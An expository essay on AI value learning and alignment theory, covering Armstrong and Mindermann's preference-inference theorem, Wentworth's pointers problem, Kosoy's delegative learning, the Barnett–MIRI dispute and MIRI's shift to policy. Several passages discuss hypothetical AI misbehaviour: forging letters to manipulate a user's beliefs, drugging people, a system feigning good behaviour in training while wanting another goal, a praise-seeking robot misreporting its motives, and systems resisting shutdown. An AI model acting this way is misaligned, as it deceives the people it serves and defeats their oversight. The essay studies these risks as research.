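Stuart Armstrong, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy started by asking what it would take for a machine to learn what a person wants, and found that they needed a good deal of agent theory to answer. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kosoy was an independent researcher with MIRI's support, according to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*.

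### Three explanations of one habit

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person it learns from is rational apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could infer about a person's preferences if it didn't know how rational the person was.

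They describe a person as two parts. The reward function R scores the things the person might do. The planner *p* turns those scores into behaviour, and includes all of the person's biases. The machine sees only the resulting policy π, which is what the person does in each situation. A pair (*p*, R) explains the behaviour if *p*(R) = π.

Consider a diner who always orders the first dish on the menu, whatever it is. At least three pairs explain this perfectly.

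| Planner | Reward for the first dish | Reward for any other dish | How the planner chooses | What a helpful robot would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | The first dish |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Any other dish |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and takes the first dish | Anything |

More ordinary explanations have the same problem. The diner may prefer soup to curry but be easily swayed by the order of the menu, or it may be the other way round. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof is one line long, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy is enough.

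More observation doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the machine can predict what the person would do in every situation. The ambiguity is therefore worse than the tank classifier's, which one labelled photograph could reduce. Armstrong and Mindermann also applied a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the machine does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

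### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured how simple a pair is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by running one on the other, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
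2. A programmer who has the policy can build any of the three pairs in the table with a few more lines of code. Finding the action with the highest reward, for example, takes a short loop.
3. All three pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.

A realistic explanation needs far more detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a person would have to specify the strength of every such bias. If that took 100 extra bits, a machine that halved an explanation's probability for each bit would assign the realistic explanation a probability about 10³⁰ times lower than that of the indifferent planner.

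Reversing both the planner and every reward in the realistic account produces another account that is about equally simple. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. A machine that assigned the two accounts equal probability would calculate an expected reward of ½R + ½(−R) = 0 for every action.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for programming languages in which the basic operations are short. They only conjectured that realistic accounts are more complex than the degenerate ones. They pointed out, among other evidence, that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently and that thousands of years of thinking about rationality haven't produced a simple formula. But the mirror image doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't pick out the right reward function.

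These results don't rule out learning people's preferences. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Designers would have to give a machine some of these assumptions.

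One possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could hold would beat her, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These goals are exact opposites, but either would explain the call. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning would see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would first have to know which parts of her brain represent cards and which represent Bob.

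In the same framework, a machine manipulates a person, or overrides their preferences, if it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves their reward function badly. This fits the robot in "Embedded Agency" that gives people a drug, but one can apply the definition only after settling what those people wanted. The theory of delegation therefore needs some normative assumptions even to specify what a successor must not do. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out the uncomfortable consequence that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

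### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for supplying the missing assumptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the machine does most of the inferring and people provide the definitions and the method.

Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences are in people's mental models and not in their behaviour. Someone who thinks "this is much worse if there are witnesses around" is comparing two situations that differ in one respect. Armstrong called this a partial preference. He acknowledged that treating such comparisons as what a person wants is a choice, which the universe doesn't force on anyone. The method goes roughly like this:

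1. Collect a person's partial preferences at one time, including those they would express if someone asked them a short hypothetical question. A long question might talk them into something new.
2. Give each preference a weight for its strength, and reduce the weight if it concerns extreme situations.
3. Let the person's preferences about their own preferences adjust these weights.
4. Extend the preferences to situations the person hasn't considered, and add them up into a single utility function.

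For example, someone's taste for cake might have a weight of 3 and their wish to be healthy a weight of 2, so the taste for cake outweighs the wish to be healthy. If they also wish they cared less about cake, and this halves the weight on cake to 1.5, the wish to be healthy outweighs the taste for cake.

Armstrong knew that human preferences are very far from a utility function. He still wanted one because he thought other kinds of preferences were less likely to stay stable when a system modified itself. He aimed for a result that was adequate rather than elegant, and estimated at least a 10% chance that it would lead to safe AI. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, which suggested a cleaner way to combine them.

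*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the wider tradition of basing alignment on preferences. It disputes the idea that people approximately maximise a utility function, which Armstrong didn't believe either. It also disputes the idea that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility. This second criticism applies better to Armstrong, since he thought a person's contradictory preferences should end up as a utility function.

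The method also depends on finding how a brain represents "witnesses". Armstrong proposed testing whether a brain state helps predict if witnesses are present. That could work for familiar objects, but a commenter pointed out that people also value conscious experience, and nobody knows how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system has any. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this. His answer to the problem of irrationality had led him to a form of ontology identification in which the world-model to interpret is a person's.

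### Letters from a friend and the happiness of ghosts

Wentworth thought this was the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he used a perfectly rational agent as a stand-in for a human. Most things in this agent's world-model are latent variables, which it infers but never observes directly. People likewise infer a friend's happiness, or even a tree, from what reaches their senses. They want the friend to be happy, not just to look happy.

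One of Wentworth's examples is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. To see the difficulty, suppose a woman wants an old friend abroad to be happy and her grandmother's ghost to be at peace. She judges her friend's happiness by the friend's letters, and the ghost's peace by how quiet the house is at night.

| | The friend | The ghost |
|---|---|---|
| What the woman observes | Cheerful letters | Quiet nights |
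| What the AI's more accurate model contains | A person living abroad | Old timber that creaks as it cools |
| How the AI could make her believe she has what she wants | Forge letters | Stop the creaking |
| How the AI could give her what she wants | Help the friend | Unclear |

Suppose a woman accurately estimates a 60% chance that her friend is happy. Forged letters would raise her estimate to 95% without changing the friend's life. Paying the friend's debts without telling the woman would raise the real chance to 90% but leave her estimate at 60%. An AI that maximises her estimate will forge the letters.

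The AI can fix this by finding the friend in its own model and working on the friend's actual happiness, since both models contain the same person. It has no good option for the ghost, because the woman's model will make bad predictions and the AI's own model contains nothing for her utility function to refer to. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. The name comes from Demski's posts on stable pointers to value.

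Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't avoid the problem. They can't predict all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their world-model at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's. The AI can't rely on behaviour either. Many people care about strangers their choices will never affect, so those choices can't show how much they care. This ambiguity would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's, which comes from not knowing how rational someone is.

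Wentworth stated the problem clearly but offered no theorem or solution. Kosoy noted in a review that the problem closely resembles de Blanc's ontological crisis, except that the translation is between a person and an AI. Demski endorsed the essay but thought no general method of translation should settle the ghost's case. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and he wanted an AI to learn how they would want to deal with that.

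Wentworth was more hopeful about a general method. The pattern "tree" helps predict so much that even an alien with a very different world-model would probably notice it. If most of what people value is like trees rather than ghosts, the AI will already have matching concepts. He called this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis, and in April 2021 he introduced a project to test it. A LessWrong post about the field's open problems still cited *The Pointers Problem* in August 2026.

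### Kosoy's advisor

Kosoy never separated values from the theory of agents, because she regarded an agent's intelligence as its ability to pursue its goals effectively. Her learning-theoretic agenda of 2018 aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligence, with value learning as one of its main parts.

She also described how behaviour can mislead even when nobody is irrational. Suppose someone declines a chess match against Garry Kasparov in which they would win or lose $100. An AI that could beat Kasparov can't tell whether this person expected to lose, didn't want the money or disliked chess. People can demonstrate a preference only if they are able to satisfy it. Kosoy therefore suggested that the AI offer advice and see what people do with it. If they happily use a winning move, they probably wanted to win.

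Her best-developed result from this period deals with irreversible mistakes. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls a state a trap if entering it permanently ruins an agent's prospects. For example, an agent might face two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it and another that leaves the agent with 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which is which, no learning algorithm can help, because the only way to find out is to press one.

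Kosoy's solution is an advisor who can act in the agent's place. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with at least some small probability. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each about both the world and the advisor, and proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and plans to act as if that hypothesis were true.
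2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it.
3. If the advisor would never take it under one of the hypotheses, the agent lets the advisor choose.
4. It updates its probabilities on what it sees, and drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely. After a fixed number of steps, it picks a new hypothesis.

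With the two buttons, the agent might guess that the left one is safe. If it were unsafe, the advisor would never press it, so the agent delegates to the advisor. When the advisor presses left, the agent learns that the button is safe and never needs to ask again.

The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the agent's expected score and the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent plans about *H* steps ahead, then, leaving out constants:

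regret ≤ *H*^(−1/4), with about *H*^(1/4) delegations

When *H* rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the bound on regret falls to a tenth of its previous value, while the number of delegations grows about tenfold. The agent therefore asks for help on a smaller share of its steps. But the bound also grows at least as fast as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With a thousand hypotheses, it would exceed 1, and so guarantee nothing, until *H* reached about 10¹⁸.

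The agent in the theorem knows the reward function from the start, so it does not have to learn values. The theorem still relates to values because Kosoy treats corrupting a person, or the channel through which the person gives feedback, as one more trap. A robot that considered drugging people would have to delegate the decision to an advisor, and if the advisor never drugged anyone, the robot would learn that doing so was unsafe.

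In comments on the 2018 agenda, Jessica Taylor asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. If an AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor, a person who doesn't understand reactors can't safely take over. Kosoy replied that the advisor could keep a diary of their reasoning, which the AI would learn to continue, so that its plans came with explanations. Taylor thought this was essentially the same as requiring the AI to be transparent. The objection is serious because the advisor is least reliable where the AI's abilities are most useful. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* similarly points out that Kosoy's scheme still needs people to behave well in certain ways.

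### Kosoy's reply to Armstrong and Mindermann

In her update *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy argued that one can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour after all, at least if the agent is capable enough. In her proposed measure, a goal scores higher if it explains why the behaviour is effective, and lower if it is complicated. Roughly, the score is the number of bits of luck a random policy would need to do as well at that goal, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Ten bits of luck correspond to odds of about one in a thousand. The example below uses invented figures for a good chess player.

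| Supposed goal | Bits of luck | Bits to describe the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| Make exactly the moves she makes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Lose at chess | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The second row is the fully rational explanation from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It fits perfectly, but describing the goal takes as much space as describing the behaviour it explains. The third row is an anti-rational explanation, which does badly because almost any policy would be better at losing. An indifferent planner would score about zero because, when nothing matters, all policies do equally well.

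This reply is promising, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because preferring goals that the agent is good at achieving is an assumption about how behaviour relates to goals. Kosoy conjectured that for an ideal agent the measure would determine the utility function almost uniquely. She later added that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might hold. She also pointed out that the inference is probably accurate only for nearly perfect agents, which don't need help. For other agents, errors in the inferred goal could cancel out the benefit of a more capable helper.

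Kosoy built the measure into an informal design called Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would find all the agents in it, identify its user as the one with whom it has a short, tight causal loop, infer that user's goals, and pursue them better than the user could. It would infer the goals only from the user as they were before the AI began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing the user. If this worked, it would provide the stable pointer that "Embedded Agency" had called for. But the design requires a mathematical account of what an agent is, most of which didn't exist yet.

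Kosoy's more recent work has mainly been on that theory. She recorded lectures on the agenda for trainee researchers in early 2024, and wrote a master's thesis on learning with hypotheses that only partly describe the world. Such hypotheses are meant to remove the need for a fully correct one, which realizability requires. Other researchers have developed the idea of an advisor further, including Plaut and colleagues and, in 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen.

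### What a defender of separation can answer

A defender of separation can accept these results and reply that some of the problems would remain even if the goal were to make diamonds. Traps would remain, because a diamond-making robot can also ruin its prospects with one bad move. The central part of the pointers problem would remain too. For diamonds, it is the problem of ontology identification, which the 2014 agenda had already placed under agent design. Wentworth himself wrote that the conceptual difficulty was in the "pointers" and not in the "values".

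On this view, value learning and the theory of agents share a subproblem, which is a reason to study agents first. Kosoy's work fits this order, because her design for learning a user's goals can't go ahead until the theory of agents is much further along. She also considered the case for the theory stronger than the case for the design.

*New year, new research agenda post* instead puts values first. It proposes to understand what people want from a superintelligent AI well enough to write down how the AI should model them, and predicts a straightforward path to a good future if this happens before anyone builds such an AI. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from anything Armstrong, Wentworth or Kosoy found. They showed that learning values requires some theory of agents, not that the theory has to wait for values.

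Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is harder for the defender to answer, because it applies directly to robust delegation, where the successor learns from someone who isn't fully rational. The successor can't work out which of its principal's actions are mistakes using a theory of agents that leaves out normative assumptions. The theorem wouldn't affect a diamond maker, whose designers tell it what to make, and it matters less for a system that avoids modelling people.

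The more assumptions are necessary, the more this weakens the case for separation. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a minimal set would be enough and that the machine could infer the rest from data. In that case, researchers could develop most of the theory of agents first and add the assumptions later. But if the assumptions include much of what people know about each other, a theory of how to trust a successor would have to contain a large part of a theory of human values.

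## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over whether specifying values was the hard part

Language models learn from human writing, which contains much of what people know about each other's wishes and mistakes. By 2023 the best models could answer everyday moral questions about as sensibly as most people. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should make MIRI's leading figures more optimistic. They had treated specifying human values as a central difficulty, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, seemed well on the way to overcoming it.

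Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, who had worked with them at MIRI for ten years, replied that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. They said the difficulty had always been making a system care about human values, not making it understand them. The dispute affects how to judge the change of headings between 2014 and 2018. If Barnett is right, MIRI stopped listing a problem it considered hard, and ordinary machine learning then solved much of it. If his critics are right, MIRI kept the most important problem, which was how to aim a system at anything at all.

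### Between understanding and caring

For Barnett, specifying values falls between understanding them and caring about them. It means having an explicit function that takes an outcome and returns a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. People could in principle connect the function to another machine, and they must be able to read its judgements. A cooking robot may know that its owner would be horrified to find the cat in the stew, but the owner can't use that knowledge if the robot lies or stays silent. Barnett didn't claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and he asked readers not to interpret his post that way.

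| Task | What it means for the robot | Barnett's view in 2023 | The view of his critics at MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding values | It can predict that the owner would object | MIRI never thought this was the problem | The same |
| Specifying values | People can ask about any outcome and get a reliable verdict | MIRI thought this was hard, and GPT-4 can nearly do it | A smaller part of the problem, and GPT-4's verdicts aren't good enough to optimise for |
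| Caring about values | Its own plans spare the cat | Uncertain, with little strong evidence either way | Most of the problem |

Barnett cited MIRI's own texts to support his reading. In his paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In his talk about the enchanted broom, he said the first fault in Mickey's goal was what it left out, and he called both learning values and acting on them critical work. Barnett took this to mean that Soares thought both were hard.

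Barnett also cited Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", in which someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should arrive alive and unhurt. Yudkowsky wrote that a complete wish would have to contain all the judgements the wisher would make, a large but finite number. Barnett concluded that the problem was to extract judgements that ordinary people already have, and that GPT-4 had extracted most of them.

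He guessed that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they reached general intelligence, too late for researchers to use that ability for alignment. Bensinger agreed that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language models so early, but denied that this had been a large part of the case for pessimism.

A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated the point without relying on what MIRI had said. He wrote that around 2015, many people on LessWrong expected designers to give a general AI a slightly wrong goal, which it would pursue to a literal extreme. Language models, he argued, usually do what the user meant, which is a claim about their behavior and not just their understanding.

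### Ball bearings and a random phone number

Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. His argument about wishes was that, because they are complicated, designers have to get something complicated into a machine's preferences, when nobody has a dependable way to put even something simple there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. A working machine might well need them, but having them is no reason to expect that anyone can build one.

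In the comments under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger argued that training that produces accurate beliefs may not produce the right preferences, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will probably also reason badly about economics, and its failed predictions will expose the fault, but it can be good at both subjects without caring about people.

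Another commenter objected that developers decide which errors training penalizes. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, a system with the wrong preferences will lose points just as surely as one with false beliefs. Bensinger replied with the example of a system that its developers train to make diamonds, but that wants to calculate digits of pi. It believes that it will get to calculate more digits if it makes diamonds for now, so it behaves exactly like the system the developers wanted, and training has nothing to correct. The commenter was unconvinced, arguing that systems acquire their "wants" from whatever behaviour developers reinforce, so developers who never reward that kind of long-range scheming needn't expect to get it.

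This part of the dispute is about what training produces. Old essays can't settle it, and neither can good behaviour during training, since a system that has the intended values and one that only acts as if it does would both behave well.

A third participant thought that what mattered was how simple the intended goal is compared with its rivals. Suppose training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit of description halves a goal's chances. If it takes 60 bits to pick out human values in the system's world-model and 50 bits to pick out some rival goal (both figures are invented), the odds favour the rival by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one. A better world-model might cut the figures to 30 and 20 bits, which would make human values much easier to pick out but leave the odds against them unchanged. This is a good reason not to infer too much from a model's fluency in ethics, though nobody knows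 the real figures, and the gap between them could also shrink.

Barnett agreed with a summary of his position as the claim that a short program can now point to human values by calling GPT and asking what is good. Bensinger pointed out that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. A commenter replied that the stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the system and share its model of the world. That removes the practical objections to the phone call, but it doesn't ensure that the rest of the system acts on the language model's answers, or that those answers remain reliable when a powerful search looks for plans the model will approve.

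### Soares's higher standard

Soares also objected to the quality of the specification. He argued that answering many easy questions as well as a person, such as what to do when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, doesn't show that a system has found a concept "robustly worth optimizing for". Even if developers somehow made a powerful system pursue exactly GPT-4's concept of "moral", he expected a bad future if the system pushed the world as far as it could in that direction.

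He didn't think ordinary people could state such a concept directly either. He thought an indirect approach was probably best, in which a system refers to what careful people would conclude after reflection. But he warned against referring to a language model's picture of those people instead, because small errors in how the model represents human reflection could grow into large differences in the conclusions.

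Barnett considered this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the older essays. He asked Soares to predict some moral reflection that people could do and models couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from 1990 or earlier and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only indirectly. The proposal seems to mainly test originality.

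MIRI's standard seems to have been this high before GPT-4. In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant wrote that a powerful search would cause trouble even if a system's judgements matched a human's perfectly. In his 2015 paper, Soares gave a similar reason for the failure of Hibbard's happy faces, which are a decent measure of happiness until something optimises for them. Soares therefore didn't invent the standard to avoid admitting a mistake.

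His reply, however, weakens the claim that the difficulty was always getting a system to care about a goal. A goal that goes wrong under strong optimisation is badly specified, even if the system cares about it completely. Soares accepted that getting the right values into a system's goals is a real problem, but he thought that working out how to aim a system at all was more than 80% of the total problem.

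### Testing both sides against the 2014 agenda

Bensinger correctly cited the 2014 agenda as proof that MIRI had never based its case on machines being bad at language. Soares and Fallenstein began its discussion of how values might be learned by saying that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would still need a reason to pursue them.

They also wrote that it would be "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. That supports Barnett, because it makes specification a separate difficulty. But their remedy was to have machines learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats, and language models have done roughly this. Barnett thinks the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them. The agenda's proposal for learning values succeeded sooner than MIRI expected, at least for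 judging outcomes that people describe in words. A current language model can explain why a room full of smiling dolls isn't as good as a room full of happy people, even if no developer anticipated the dolls.

The passage on ambiguity is harder to assign to either side. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system to notice what its training data leave open and ask about it. If a cooking robot gets rewards only for good dinners, and its owner praises every good dinner, the data fit at least two motives, making good dinners and getting praise.

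| Situation | A robot that wants good dinners | A robot that wants praise |
|---|---|---|
| Training: a good dinner gets praise | Cooks the good dinner | Cooks the good dinner |
| Later: a bad dinner would get more praise | Cooks the good dinner | Cooks the bad dinner |

A robot that understands human affairs as well as a language model does could explain the difference between these motives to its owner, but that doesn't determine which one it acquired in training. If it acquired the wrong one, that would be a failure to specify the goal under the agenda, since the examples didn't single out good dinners. Yudkowsky and Bensinger would consider it a failure to make the robot care about the right thing.

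Ambiguity identification is therefore hard to classify as a problem of either understanding or caring. Language models have made the original version easier, because they can recognise an unclear request and ask about it. Another version, in which the doubt is about the system's own motives, remains a problem. Asking the system may not help in that case, because a robot that wants praise has a reason to give the answer its owner would like.

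### Two routes to alignment

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky had divided approaches to alignment into two routes, and he thought neither would work. One was to build a sovereign that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so that it would be safe even if nobody could stop it. The other was to build a corrigible AGI, which doesn't share all of humanity's values but still lets people correct it. He warned that people could persuade themselves that alignment was easy by switching between the two whenever one ran into trouble.

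A year before Barnett's post, the complexity of values was still Yudkowsky's main reason for giving up on the sovereign, one of the two routes. He thought human values were too "weird and complicated" to teach to a machine on the first try. His objection covered the training data, the method of learning and the thing to be learned.

He thought a corrigible system was less hopeless but still unworkable, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. He compared building one to training a system on arithmetic until it grasps how addition works, then getting it to answer 555 to 222 + 222 as a special case. It might give that answer in training, but it would probably stop when given new problems. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself.

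Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody knew how to use rewards and sensor readings to direct a system at particular things in the world, rather than at the readings themselves. This is the problem of the sandwich and the printed picture from the 2016 agenda, which was still unsolved six years later. It applies on both routes. He would have been satisfied with a powerful system that didn't kill literally everyone, but he thought existing techniques wouldn't achieve even that.

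Kosoy disagreed about which route was harder. She argued that "the utility function of a given agent" is a natural concept that probably has a short mathematical description, while "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" is not, because the word "undesirable" leaves so much unspecified. Learning what people want might therefore be easier than a limited task. Yudkowsky replied that people don't have a utility function, and that their preferences about unfamiliar outcomes are very hard to extract from data about familiar ones. He still rated coherent extrapolated volition as much harder than corrigibility. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly suggests that a project might choose that target for its second AI, after first building a limited one.

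Kosoy's argument is the more serious challenge to MIRI's order of work. If she is right, working on a limited task before human values could mean postponing the easier problem. Her argument depends on whether mathematicians can describe an agent's goals briefly enough, and her conjecture about this was false in its original form.

In the discussion of Barnett's post, Yudkowsky called language models a small reason for hope, since they might let developers put readable sentences at the centre of a system's thinking. He saw the rise of deep learning, the method used to train them, as a much larger reason for pessimism, because the neural networks it produces are so opaque. He also wanted a system to value things like corrigibility and having a low impact, and doubted that it could learn these from records of everyday human life. A commenter pointed out that people do write about such ideas,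 so a model can learn what they mean. The same disagreement arises here, since a model that can define corrigibility needn't be corrigible.

### MIRI gives up on solving it in time

By then MIRI had largely stopped trying to solve either half of the problem itself. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that in December 2020 Soares had declared its 2017 research programme largely a failure. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Bensinger explained that the research was producing results, but too slowly to matter if AGI was close. MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and writing up its views. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

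The same update set out three aims: an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, communication with a broad public, and research. MIRI expected research to be the lowest priority. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about a technical solution, and were surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the risk after ChatGPT appeared. In a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. She thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help develop safety standards.

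MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that public communication and policy had become the top priority. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with the agent foundations team. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella. A staff member said the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the research existed.

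The team had no new institution to go to. A small organisation called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received relatively little, so for a while researchers had to seek funding individually. Later in 2024, MIRI described its research as the work of a new technical governance team and some alignment work, "though much less than before".

In MIRI's 2017 plan, a limited AGI would end the period of acute danger before humanity settled what it wanted. After its turn to policy, MIRI wanted a treaty to do this instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also came to think that people shouldn't attempt alignment with their present abilities and should leave it to people with enhanced minds, which would put off the choice of values even further.

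It also means nobody has run the best test of whether values are separable from the theory of agents, because MIRI never finished a theory that could have made it easier to give a system a goal. MIRI's reasons for stopping were about speed, so they are little evidence that leaving values until last was wrong. They do show the risk of that order, since MIRI's researchers, by their own estimate, ran out of time before they reached values. One employee, giving a personal opinion in the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, still called agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to how others discuss agency.

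MIRI now addresses mainly people outside the field. In 2025 it published *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, and Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "anyone" in the title fits Soares's 2017 argument that good intentions make no difference while nobody can aim such a system.

### Values written in prose

Meanwhile, AI developers have started to write values down. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic has a constitution that explains how its model Claude should act and why.

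This looks like what Soares and Fallenstein considered implausible, but neither document fully states anyone's intentions. Both rely on a reader that already knows a great deal about people. In 2014, "cure cancer without doing anything bad" was a useless instruction because a machine wouldn't have the background knowledge that gives "bad" its meaning. Language models have much of this knowledge, so "minimise harm" can now guide them. This is the strongest part of Barnett's case, because an obstacle that took up much of the 2014 section on values has become much smaller.

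A model must still be trained to follow the document, however, and one that follows it during training may have a different motive, like the robot that wants praise. Yudkowsky had predicted in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that a system's abilities would carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour.

Critics of MIRI can fairly ask what evidence would show that a model cares. One commenter on Barnett's post asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another, Vojta Kovarik, accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense. He thought the problem was to make powerful systems care robustly, including in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. He would become more optimistic if developers could build a model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, without separate input or output filters. This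 version of MIRI's claim is more useful because experiments can provide evidence against it.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* reports that models trained only to predict text have remained predictors as they grew, which is evidence against the older fear that they would turn into agents with goals of their own. The author lowered the estimated probability of that danger from 5–10% to 1–5%. The main problem of motivation in practice has instead been misaligned personas, in which a model takes on a character its developers didn't want. A model trained on a wide range of text can play many characters, good and bad, and developers still have to make sure that training selects the right one.
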